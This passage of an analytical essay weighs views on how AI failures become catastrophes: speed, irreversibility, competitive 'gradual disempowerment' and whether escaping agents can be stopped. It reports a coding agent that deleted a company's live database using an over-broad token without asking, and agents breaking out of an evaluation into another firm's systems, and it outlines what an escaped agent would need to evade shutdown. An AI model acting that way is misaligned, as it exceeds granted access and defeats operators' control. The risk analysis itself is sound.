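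Hammond and colleagues regard speed as the feature that distinguishes flash crashes from other feedback loops. Competition pushes trading firms to use programs much faster than the people overseeing them, so those people are less able to react when something goes wrong. The researchers expect more such instability as fast agents spread to other fields. The instability could be worse if a vast number of apparently different agents run on a few AI models, because those agents might all react to the same signal in the same way.

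Most of this is extrapolation. Hammond and colleagues mostly describe research on small abstract games and simple learning programs, and they knew of no chaotic dynamics among leading AI systems. The argument about competition seems stronger to me because it needs no special mathematics. A firm that slows its agents down so that people can follow them loses the advantage it bought them for.

Some experts share the concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasons in between. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks, including the risk from multiple interacting agents. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments added no new safeguards.

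One anonymous participant warned that interacting agents could exploit vulnerabilities faster than people can intervene. Another expected people to lose track of millions of agents while depending on them too heavily to "just turn it off". The second comment is about dependence rather than speed, but it also describes the officials in the example, who cannot halt the process and can only correct it.

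These comments show little more than that informed people take the possibility seriously. The probabilities are averages of personal judgements, and Saeri and colleagues counted a financial loss above $100 billion as catastrophic even if nobody died. A very bad outage could cause a loss that large without bringing a country close to running out of food.

### The record of cascades that burn out

Critics of this view can point out that cascades like these tend to end. Hammond and colleagues put the losses in the flash crash at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and shares recovered most of that the same afternoon. AWS recovered from its outage within a day. Both were among the most serious failures of their kind, but neither came close to being a national catastrophe.

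This is partly because a runaway loop usually consumes something it needs to continue. Falling prices eventually attract buyers, and programs that sell to reduce their holdings run out of things to sell. When a loop has no such limit, as with the expired leases, people can still dismantle it at their own pace, because it does nothing new while they work. On this account, a fast cascade does its damage in a burst, and people can then repair it.

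The reply to this view is that the harm from a fast cascade depends on what it is connected to. Share prices can return to their old level within minutes because nothing physical has to be rebuilt. A few minutes of errors could do much more harm in a system that controls equipment. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives the example of a mistake in a decentralised, AI-driven power grid that blacks out a wide area and brings society to a halt. It does not estimate how likely this is.

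A cascade may also disable the tools that people need for repairs. This happened to a small extent in the AWS outage, when some of the company's internal tools stopped working and engineers had to restore them before they could make further progress. Customers could not open support cases for almost three hours. If the failure had also taken down the engineers' communications and the power to their buildings, the claim that people can take their time repairing a loop would have been much weaker.

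I find this reply convincing as far as it goes. The record comes mostly from systems whose owners could tolerate failure, so it is reassuring about markets and cloud services and is much weaker evidence about weapons or power grids. But if the outcome depends on what a cascade is connected to, as the reply implies, speed alone is not sufficient for catastrophe.

### A flash war

The most extreme version of the reply connects a fast cascade to weapons. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes a "flash war" between two countries. Each uses AI to monitor the other's arsenal, hoping to deter an attack, and sets the system to retaliate automatically with all-out annihilation if it detects one. One of the systems malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Neither country wanted the war, and the failure didn't have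 to get around any barriers because there was no time to put them up.

Parts of this have already happened. Automatic systems that warn countries of attack have raised false alarms. In 1979, a training scenario on American warning computers looked like a Soviet attack. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist. Both times people doubted or checked the warning, and nobody retaliated.

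The later steps have no known precedent:

- No country is known to have let a machine order all-out retaliation with no person involved. The nearest case is probably the Soviet system called Perimeter, which by most accounts left the last decision to officers in a bunker.
- No false alarm has ever led to a nuclear launch.
- No two countries have fought an all-out nuclear war, and whether one would kill everyone is disputed.

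If the scenario could happen at all, a catastrophe does not require adaptivity. But the scenario does not show how often fast cascades would end this way. The actual false alarms are evidence that people can prevent such an outcome when they have even a few minutes and permission to doubt the machine.

Critch's second version removes that permission. People watch the output of the detection systems, but they have public instructions to retaliate if a system reports an attack. A malfunction misinforms one team, the team follows its instructions, and the result is the same. This counts against the view that speed is the whole explanation, since a person could have refused at the decisive moment. Both versions involve a policy of answering major threats with major threats, which Critch regards as an essential cause of the war.

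Speed still matters. Critch notes that a slow war gives people more chances to make peace, and if a false alarm took a week to lead to a launch, they would have time to find the faulty sensor. A few minutes may not be enough, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

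## The view that irreversibility decides

The missile in the flash war is dangerous both because it is fast and because officers can't call it back. If they could do so at any moment before impact, a false alarm would be expensive and embarrassing but not catastrophic. People who think irreversibility decides whether a failure is catastrophic generalize from this case. On their view, it matters little whether the failure became irreversible in seconds or in months, or whether anything was trying to make that happen.

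On this view, speed and adaptivity matter only when they lead to harm that nobody can repair. A very fast cascade causes only a brief disruption if people can reverse it afterwards. But if a slow cascade that doesn't adapt destroys the only copy of something people need, they may lose everything that depended on it.

### Cancelled trades and Knight Capital

The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, reversed some of the damage from the 2010 flash crash after the market closed. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities that had gone through at prices more than 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels. Many more trades at badly depressed prices stood.

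Nothing makes 60% a natural dividing line. When the SEC (2010) approved new rules that September, it explained that the old ones let the exchanges choose any threshold of at least 10% for an event of this kind. The exchanges chose 60%, through a process that traders found unclear. BATS, one of the exchanges, said that it took so long to announce which trades would be cancelled because the exchanges had to agree on the percentage. Suppose a share stood at $40 at 2:40. Someone who sold it in a panic for $15 got it back, but someone who sold it for $17 was left $23 worse off.

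The new rules removed much of this freedom. If an event affected 20 or more securities, the exchanges would usually cancel trades at least 30% away from a reference price and let the rest stand. They could no longer cite extraordinary market conditions to cancel more. An exchange could make an exception for a malfunction only if it was in the exchange's own systems, not those of a firm trading there.

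Knight Capital, a broker whose trading made up about a tenth of the US share market, had a software malfunction on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it to abandoned code in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the program's functions in 2003 but left it in place, and in 2005 moved the counter that signalled to this function that an order was complete. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on only seven of the program's eight servers. The new software reused a switch that had once started the abandoned function, and orders with that switch still started it on the eighth server. The function then kept trading because it no longer received a count of what it had already traded.

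The program turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven healthy servers, which then malfunctioned in the same way. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

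According to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*, the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. Most of Knight's trades were probably too close to normal prices to qualify for cancellation. In Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, the head of the SEC explains that there was "not a good reason to socialize the losses" from one firm's technology mistakes. Knight's shareholders lost 70% of their equity, and a group of other firms rescued the company.

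The trades in both episodes were entries in computer records, and the exchanges could have cancelled any of them. Whether a trade was cancelled depended on a threshold and a judgement about who ought to bear the loss. So reversibility depends partly on rules that people make, and they can make those rules in advance.

Several firms warned the SEC that cancelling trades under such rules can cause losses for people who thought they were protected. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at $15 during a crash and sells them to someone else at $30. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader has to find 1,000 shares to deliver, perhaps at $40. Traders who fear this may hold back until they know which trades will stand, or rush to protect themselves, and either reaction can make a volatile market worse.

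A cancellation rule also can't undo physical harm, such as a burnt-out transformer or a patient's death. Knight's loss, by contrast, was largely a transfer, because the people on the other side of its trades kept the money. A transfer can ruin a firm without making the country much poorer, and an exchange can reverse it by editing a record.

Knight's loss also fits the view that speed decides. The firm lost roughly $10 million a minute, so if the loss built up evenly, a halt after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million and saved the firm. But a rule that cancelled all the faulty trades would have spared Knight nearly all of the loss even after 45 minutes, and would have saved the firm however late the halt came.

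### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, said that an AI agent had deleted the company's live database in nine seconds and left no usable backup. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026) identifies the agent as the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had run into a mismatch in its login credentials and decided to fix it without asking. The company's systems were down for more than 30 hours.

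Two days after first posting, Crane wrote that Railway, the company that hosted the database, had recovered the data, which the first reports had treated as lost. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's version of events. The agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send a delete command. The token gave access to the whole account, far more than the job needed. The command also made the backups look unavailable on Railway's dashboard, but Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, whether or not a customer has asked for backups.

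PocketOS therefore suffered a long outage rather than a permanent loss, which makes it a better case for the view than the original story was. The deletion was too quick for anyone to interrupt, and the agent was modestly adaptive, since it found a way around an obstacle. Yet the company kept its data because the command did not reach one of the copies. Without that copy, the same agent sending the same command could have put PocketOS out of business.

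It also shows how hard irreversibility is to judge during an emergency. Crane had every reason to find out whether the data still existed, and for about two days it seemed to be gone. Mistaking a permanent loss for a recoverable one is probably more dangerous. A company that believes it has backups may discover only when it needs them that they stopped working a year ago.

Railway has since extended its 48-hour window for undoing deletions to programs that use its API. Previously, only people who deleted data through the dashboard had that window. Railway now also delays the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab says the aim is to put the point of no return as far as possible from a single click.

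People who hold the other views can describe this reform in their own terms. A 48-hour window is about 19,000 times as long as nine seconds, so Railway has in effect given people more time to respond. The window also helps much less against a system whose goal is to destroy the data, because such a system could stay quiet for two days or look for the copies at the other site. The PocketOS agent did neither, because it was trying to fix a login problem and keeping the data deleted was not part of its goal. Whether harm is reversible can therefore depend on whether the system that caused it is also working to prevent the repair.

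### Option value and repeated ruin

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published an argument from environmental economics that people should pay to keep harm reversible even before they know what will go wrong. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) restates it for a piece of land that its owner can either preserve or develop. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year.

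Suppose that development will turn out to be worth either 10 or −8 compared with preservation, each with a 50% chance. The average is 1, so an owner who has to decide now and for good should develop. An owner who can wait a year and find out will develop only in the good case, which is worth 5 on average. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 4, and the owner should wait unless a year's delay costs more than that. If D is the future benefit of development and P that of preservation, the general expression is

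option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

This value can never be negative. It does not depend on risk aversion, as Fisher points out, but it does require that the owner learn something by waiting. It is also less certain that holding back is better when the choice is how much to develop, not just whether to. An agent that deletes a file instead of archiving it loses this value, even if it is right nine times out of ten that nobody will want the file again.

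Option value concerns a single decision, but the case for the view gets stronger when a risk recurs. Suppose that each serious failure among AI agents has a 1% chance of causing a loss from which a country cannot recover. The chance of getting through 100 such failures is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If the loss were recoverable, the country would suffer about one large loss in every hundred failures and then carry on. It cannot carry on after an unrecoverable loss, so it cannot offset that loss against the 99 failures that did not cause one. To have a 90% chance of getting through all 100, it would need to reduce the risk to about 0.1% per failure.

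The 1% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the risk stays the same. People usually learn from failures. If they learned enough from each one to cut the next one's risk by a tenth, the chance of getting through 100 would be about 90% instead of 37%. But a country can apply those lessons only if it survives the failure, and learning that fast is less likely with goal-seekers than with runaway loops.

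### A scale that joins stopping with undoing

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offer a scale for how badly people could lose control of AI. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios in which people lose control, and could put an economic cost on 12 of them. Their scale rates failures by severity, meaning how many people are affected and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt.

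| Band | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deviation | Some harm, fairly easy to contain, costing less than about $1.4 billion | An AI system deletes a company's database against instructions |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and recovery is slow |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, and permanent | Human extinction |

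The $1.4 billion threshold is adjusted for inflation from one that the US government once used for cyberattacks of national importance. By cost alone, Knight's loss would fall below it, and PocketOS's outage far below it. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in the middle band, and the other four end in extinction.

Stix and colleagues use "persistence" to mean how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more damage and to stop any harmful process it has already started. They compare this to catching a row of dominoes partway through its fall. The term does not cover how hard it is to repair the damage already done. Yet they also describe strict loss of control as permanent, meaning that nothing anyone did later would allow society to recover. The distinction between stopping harm and undoing it therefore disappears at the top of their scale.

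In ordinary cases, it is easy to separate how hard harm is to stop from how hard it is to undo. An agent that publishes a hospital's patient records and then shuts itself down is trivial to stop, but nobody can make the records private again. An agent that keeps restarting itself to rename files might be very hard to stop, but a backup would restore every name in an hour. Someone who thinks irreversibility decides whether a failure is catastrophic would consider the hospital case the serious one, and would object that a scale measuring only how hard harm is to interrupt ranks it too low.

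The published graph cannot show whether such cases are common, because Stix and colleagues used a single estimate of economic cost to score both persistence and severity, so every scenario gets the same score on both. They accept that the two can differ but think them close enough for these 12 scenarios. That is reasonable for ranking outcomes from bad to worst, but the scale then provides no evidence about which factor made an outcome bad.

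A total cost can also hide the difference between lasting harm and harm that people reverse. The flash crash briefly wiped out about $1 trillion in share value, which would put it far into the middle band. Counting only the losses that remained at the end of the day would put it much lower.

Stix and colleagues do give the view some support in their discussion of causes. They argue that ordinary malfunctions, without any misaligned goal, could trigger even the worst outcomes. They also expect malfunctions to continue even if researchers learn to give AI systems the right goals. If they are right, preventing bad goals would not be enough to prevent unrecoverable harm. But this argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate the probability of any of the scenarios.

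Official definitions of loss of control differ on whether the loss must be irreversible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and leaves open whether they could regain that ability later. The International AI Safety Report requires AI systems to be outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Read literally, the European wording could cover an agent that deletes a database against instructions, although Stix and colleagues doubt that its drafters meant to go so far. The report's wording would not cover this case, because the database's owner is back in control within minutes. Two people can therefore disagree about whether an incident was a loss of control simply because one of them includes irreversibility in the definition.

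### Whether the view is true by definition

The same problem affects the most extreme outcomes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A setback from which humanity fully recovers doesn't count under either definition. The claim that irreversibility decides whether a failure is an existential catastrophe is therefore true by definition, and an engineer can't use it to work out which failures to worry about.

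If a catastrophe only requires harm on a national scale, the harm need not be irreversible for society as a whole. A country can lose a tenth of its income to a banking collapse and regain it within a few years, and most people would still call the collapse a catastrophe. If irreversible harm to individuals is enough, however, almost any national disaster qualifies as irreversible, because almost all of them kill people. Irreversibility is then necessary but of little use for telling disasters apart.

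Irreversibility is not sufficient either. Jarvis's leak of a Social Security number was irreversible in practice, but it was a small harm to one simulated person. People routinely do irreversible things, such as sending emails and cutting down trees, without disaster. Irreversible harm is catastrophic only on a large enough scale, and we would still need to explain how it reached that scale.

The view still includes a causal claim. One way to test it is to hold the cause of a failure fixed and change only whether people can repair the harm. PocketOS comes close to such a test at the scale of one company. The copies at the other site did not change how quickly the agent acted or how it chose its actions, but because of them the company had an outage rather than a possible bankruptcy. Knight is similar, if we imagine a different rule about cancelling trades. Nobody has a comparable pair of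 cases at the scale of a country.

Harm at that scale also tends to start out reversible and become irreversible. If a payment outage goes on long enough, businesses close and people who cannot buy food or medicine may die, even though the fault has not changed. How long a country has before this happens depends on things like its stocks of food, the amount of cash in circulation and whether shops are willing to sell on credit. A country can improve any of these without knowing what will cause the outage.

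A falsifiable version of the view is that the distance to the point of no return explains more about which failures become catastrophes than their speed or adaptivity does. This is plausible for comparisons between systems. Share trading has survived some extremely fast failures because exchanges can cancel trades and prices can recover, whereas a much slower failure in a country's only vaccine factory might do lasting harm.

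This view is much less plausible for comparisons within one system. Two failures in the same power grid start at the same distance from the point of no return, so if only one reaches it, something else must explain the difference, such as how fast the damage grew or whether it continued after operators intervened.

The distance to the point of no return can also change. A goal-seeker that deletes backups shortens it, and so does a cascade that happens to disable the tools people need for repairs. In both cases, irreversibility results partly from the factors that are supposed to be alternatives to it.

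People may not be able to tell when loss of control becomes irreversible. Stix and colleagues call it a potentially creeping problem, because the harm may appear long after people could have changed course. This would be especially difficult if people lost influence gradually, with no single failure to alert them.

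## The view that competition can resist intervention without anyone intending the result

People could also gradually lose influence by competing with each other. Companies and governments might hand more and more decisions to AI because those that held back would lose out to those that did not. Most might regret where this was leading, but none could end it by stopping alone.

People who hold this view agree that a process is dangerous if it gets round whatever blocks it, but they think it needs neither a goal nor speed. Andrew Critch, who also devised the flash war scenario, calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic because it does not depend on any particular agent, whether a person, a company or an AI system.

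### From a walk to an economy

Critch's first example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Whoever is at the front tends to choose the way, but that person can change during the walk. If you want to keep one member of the group away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change everyone's mind than to persuade that one person.

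The example is imperfect because everyone in the group wants to reach the restaurant. Competition can produce the same persistence without a shared aim. Suppose every shopkeeper in a town would like Sundays off. One opens on Sundays and takes customers from the rest, so the others open too. If the first shop then goes bankrupt, the others keep opening on Sundays, because each would still lose customers by closing alone.

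Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who helped Critch with the concept, says that "agent-agnostic" describes cases where roles and market structure explain the outcome better than particular firms' choices do. Someone studying the town would learn more from the number of shops and the law on opening hours than from any shopkeeper's character.

### The production web

Critch's main example is a story about an economy that automates itself:

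1. Competing software companies sell AI tools that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that do not use them fall behind.
2. The most automated firms negotiate fastest and trade increasingly with each other. In materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from firms outside it.
3. AI tools take over engineering too, including upgrades to the management software. Nearly all the human staff leave, with generous payments.
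4. Goods become very cheap. Regulators cannot follow how the firms make them, and competition law gives them little to act on while consumers seem to benefit.
5. People eventually agree that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The firms gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

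Critch then changes who does what, but all the versions end the same way. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the firms instead of being bypassed, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom, so stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Shutting down the web would mean civil war with the firms and everyone who depends on them. In a fast version, software organisations trading in a new digital currency go from launch to covering the Earth with factories in about two years.

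Critch wrote all of the stories, so their similar endings are not evidence that a real economy would end the same way. The stories do clarify the claim that the order of events and the identity of the firms matter much less than the pressure on all of them.

### Why stopping one firm changes little

Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations the way a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. A firm that automates less than its rivals has higher costs and loses customers until it catches up or closes. Nobody has to supervise this, because customers cause the correction by choosing the cheaper product.

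Suppose a regulator shuts down the most reckless of ten firms. Its customers go to the other nine, which now have more money to spend on the same kind of automation. If the regulator instead makes that firm adopt a safer but slower AI system, the firm loses business to rivals that still use faster ones. Both interventions change what the targeted firm does, but competition among the firms to automate continues much as before.

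A temporary halt for everyone, like the pause that ended the flash crash, would not help much either. If a government suspended the use of management software for a year, the software would still be cheaper than managers when the year ended.

Competition differs from an agent that works around barriers to reach a goal, because it has no plan and cannot hide. A law that removes the advantage of automating also removes the pressure to automate. But the participants do have goals. Firms that profit from automation will lobby against the law, and the governments that could pass it are competing too.

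### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest later statement of the view in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, and offer two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and boycotting. The systems also depend on people to function, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

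Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US output at about 60% and consumer spending's share at about 70%. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and with them much of their influence over what firms produce.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments that rely on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would have even less reason to listen to its citizens.

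Culture has depended on people to pass it on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers. A small example of a pattern spreading through AI is "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so it entered the text that companies use to train later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Microsoft could change its own chatbot, but that would not remove Sydney from other companies' training data.

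Each of these losses makes the others harder to reverse. People without wages might ask the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. The state would then be supporting its citizens instead of relying on them for revenue, so they would have less influence over it just as they came to depend on it more. Companies that gain from replacing people can also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

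Skills may disappear as well. Firms and workers have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect machines to take it over, even if the machines are not yet good at it. If a country later wanted people to do the work again, few might know how.

People as a whole could lose control even if each AI system did what its operator asked, without any breakthrough, conspiracy or malfunction. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain wealthy but can no longer steer their societies. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

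The claim that this would be permanent needs its own support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people must lose both their effective influence and every realistic means of regaining it, so dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough. The argument that the losses reinforce each other therefore matters more than the argument that AI will replace workers, because a society could recover from mass unemployment if its voters still controlled the state.

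### Where would the resources go?

Beneath Critch's post, the alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano objected that the AI systems in the story were failing to serve their owners. Christiano asked at what point a firm whose AI did serve its shareholders would use its resources against their interests. Such a firm could automate fully, trade with other automated firms and invest as efficiently as any of them, and still hand over the proceeds when the shareholders wanted them. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. An AI chief executive that saw disaster coming would presumably tell the board.

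Critch replied that serving owners is a matter of degree. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly and adjusts to its wishes. These meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even if the AI warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but they fail to agree on this. Each concession is a reasonable response to the others, and together they remove people from control.

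Christiano answered that an AI system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want is a standard example of misalignment. He also doubted that looking after people would cost a firm much. If everyone else saves 99% of their income and you save 95%, he estimated, your share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the loss is closer to a third, which helps his case.)

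Much of the disagreement is about how large the advantage of dropping human control would be. Suppose that firms without human review produce 1% of all output, and that their output grows relative to everyone else's by a fixed percentage each year. With an advantage of 2% a year, they need about 230 years to reach half of all output, and with 50% they need about 11. If a government closes half of these firms before then, it delays this by about 35 years in the first case and less than two in the second. Christiano expects something like the first case if AI systems serve their owners well. Critch thinks the advantage could be substantial early on, when it matters most.

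Critch also suggested that the parts of rival economies devoted to production would cooperate with each other and overwhelm the societies they came from. Christiano asked why they would cooperate, since an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold its methods to them. Critch did not give a concrete example, and this suggestion seems to be the weakest part of his case.

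Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubted that the major powers would let it happen. They have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and there are few enough of them to negotiate. If their AI advisers were honest, their leaders would know what was coming. Critch still thought there was at least a 10% chance of a race this century in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3%. Kulveit and colleagues report that by 2024 he saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually give up control to advanced AI and die out as a result. These estimates are one person's judgements, and the commenters, who had seen the same arguments, were much less worried.

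Christiano's objection succeeds against the claim that competition would destroy people even if every AI system served its owner well. It is weaker against the claim that competition would lead people to deploy systems that serve them less well, because a method for building trustworthy AI does not help much if the firms that use it go out of business. Critch was defending something closer to this second claim.

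### Owners, kings and protesters

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, raises a similar objection to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). If wages disappear, income goes to whoever owns capital, and by default the owners are people. They could have AI systems invest for them, and their spending would still influence culture. Davidson accepts that most people could lose power this way, but finds it hard to see how a few dozen political leaders and company heads would lose theirs if they had truthful AI advisers. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

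Kulveit replied that formal power need not remain real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much they collect or how it is spent. AI systems that serve a government or a company might likewise serve the institution while bypassing whoever nominally runs it. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were beheaded, and later British kings gave way partly because they knew this. On that reading, the history of monarchy looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders than a slow drift.

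Ownership may also be less secure than wages. A worker who loses their savings can earn more money, as one of the replies to Davidson points out, but a pensioner who loses their pension may have nothing to fall back on. If everyone lived on dividends or state payments, one change in the law could do far more damage than it could today.

Davidson then tried to construct the most convincing version of the threat himself. In his scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies, and hundreds of others adapt their models. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering systems that give unwelcome warnings. Rival countries can't agree to slow down because neither will let the other's AI inspect its own AI closely enough to verify a deal. Davidson found this scenario coherent and more persuasive than he had expected, but still thought it less of a threat than AI systems that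 seek power.

This dispute is partly about who would be left in control. If harm on a national scale counts as a catastrophe, a country where everyone except a few hundred owners lost their power could still have suffered one.

A different objection is that people would fight back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down. In the 1810s, English textile workers smashed power looms, and in 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Skilled professionals who lose work may be better at organising than the textile workers were. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which would make a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

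This is a serious gap in the argument, although Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and expect AI surveillance to make it harder. Jedlička himself notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Differences between countries could help by showing people that another way is possible, or hurt by giving firms somewhere to move, as in Critch's story.

### Rules that apply to everyone at once

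A law closing every shop on Sundays could give the shopkeepers that day off again. No shop would lose customers to another in the town, so the owners might well support it. Critch recommends interventions like this, which reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level or help rivals cooperate. He also wants developers to make individual AI systems safer, and sees the two approaches as complementary.

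For AI, Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue to help pay for human participation. In the example of firms without human review, a tax that cancelled their advantage would stop their share from growing, whether that advantage was 2% or 50%. But the larger the advantage, the higher the tax would have to be, and the more a firm would gain by evading it. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps.

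The rules also have to cover all the important competitors. Jedlička recalls that British railway companies fought over the width of their tracks until Parliament settled the matter in 1846. Parliament had authority over all of them, but nobody has authority over all the countries developing AI. If only some countries accept limits, the strongest economies may be the ones where people have given up the most control.

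Competition can also help people control AI. Critch supports a proposal for private regulators to compete at finding better ways to do this, because a regulatory market might keep up with the technology when a single agency could not. If one regulator failed, another could take over its work, so the persistence that comes from competition would be useful here.

### Signs that such a process is under way

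The clearest evidence would come from cases in which one participant stops. If a company withdraws a risky product and competitors quickly supply the same thing to its customers, the process has survived the intervention. If total risky activity instead falls and stays down, the company mattered more than the view implies. Researchers could also compare firms that keep human review with similar firms that drop it. If the view is right, the firms that keep review will lose business or abandon it. If they keep both the review and their business for years, the competitive pressure is probably weak.

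Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking broader measures, such as what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how much of the most popular culture people still create. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests also looking at teams of humans and AI assistants, which people will probably compete with before they compete with autonomous agents. Those teams could win on efficiency while producing work that reflects human values less well. If researchers found that shortfall growing as such teams took over an industry, it would support the view even though people were still doing some of the work.

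These measures need a sensible baseline. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether societies serve people as well today as Kulveit and colleagues assume. If they don't, some of what looks like a new loss of influence may be an old problem. Finding that officials merely approve what AI recommends would also not establish that competition was responsible. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system with no rivals could rationally bring about the same end state, in which people keep their formal authority but it has no force.

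The hardest problem may be knowing when to intervene. Davidson thinks a gradual process gives people a chance to study it and respond as it develops, with help from AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in military systems the decline in human control may be too subtle to detect until people have ceded authority, and suggests following the same systems over long periods. A slow process leaves time to intervene, but people can use that time only if they can tell harmful delegation from useful delegation. A general who accepts an AI system's advice nine times out of ten may have lost the ability to overrule it, or may be getting good advice.

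## The view that weak goal-seekers can still be stopped

Unlike competition, an AI agent runs on computers that somebody can switch off. People who hold this view accept that agents get round barriers, sometimes several in a row. They doubt that this is enough for a catastrophe, because an agent can get past every barrier and still depend on something that people control, as EURISKO depended on organisers who could cancel its tournament.

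The best test of this view so far came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and into another company's systems. They got around one intervention within two days, but people still stopped them.

### What an agent needs after it gets out

An agent that gets out of its test environment usually still depends on its operator's machines. It may be able to run commands on a stranger's computer, but the language model that chooses those commands is still running on the operator's hardware. If the operator stops the model, any programs the agent left behind can only carry on with the instructions they already have. To end this dependence, the agent would need a copy of the model, or another model about as good, on hardware that the operator can't reach. Large models need expensive hardware, and somebody has to pay for it.

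Narrow aims also limit the harm. An agent that is trying to pass a test has no use for most of what it could seize, and no reason to continue once the test is over. AI theorists often point out that almost any goal gives an agent some reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it reach the goal. But that reason may be weak. For example, an agent with three days to finish a task gains little from a plan that takes three months.

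Operators also cap the number of tokens an agent may use, and an agent that reaches the cap stops wherever it is in its task.

Finally, agents leave traces that people can find. Their commands appear in the logs of the machines they use, and agents that cooperate have to send each other messages. Each barrier gives people another chance to notice an agent, so one that gets past most barriers may still be caught if there are enough barriers and they don't all fail for the same reason.

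An agent's skill at getting round barriers doesn't by itself remove any of these limits. But the last one only helps if somebody reads the logs, and somebody has to decide to switch off the computers.

### The argument from resilience

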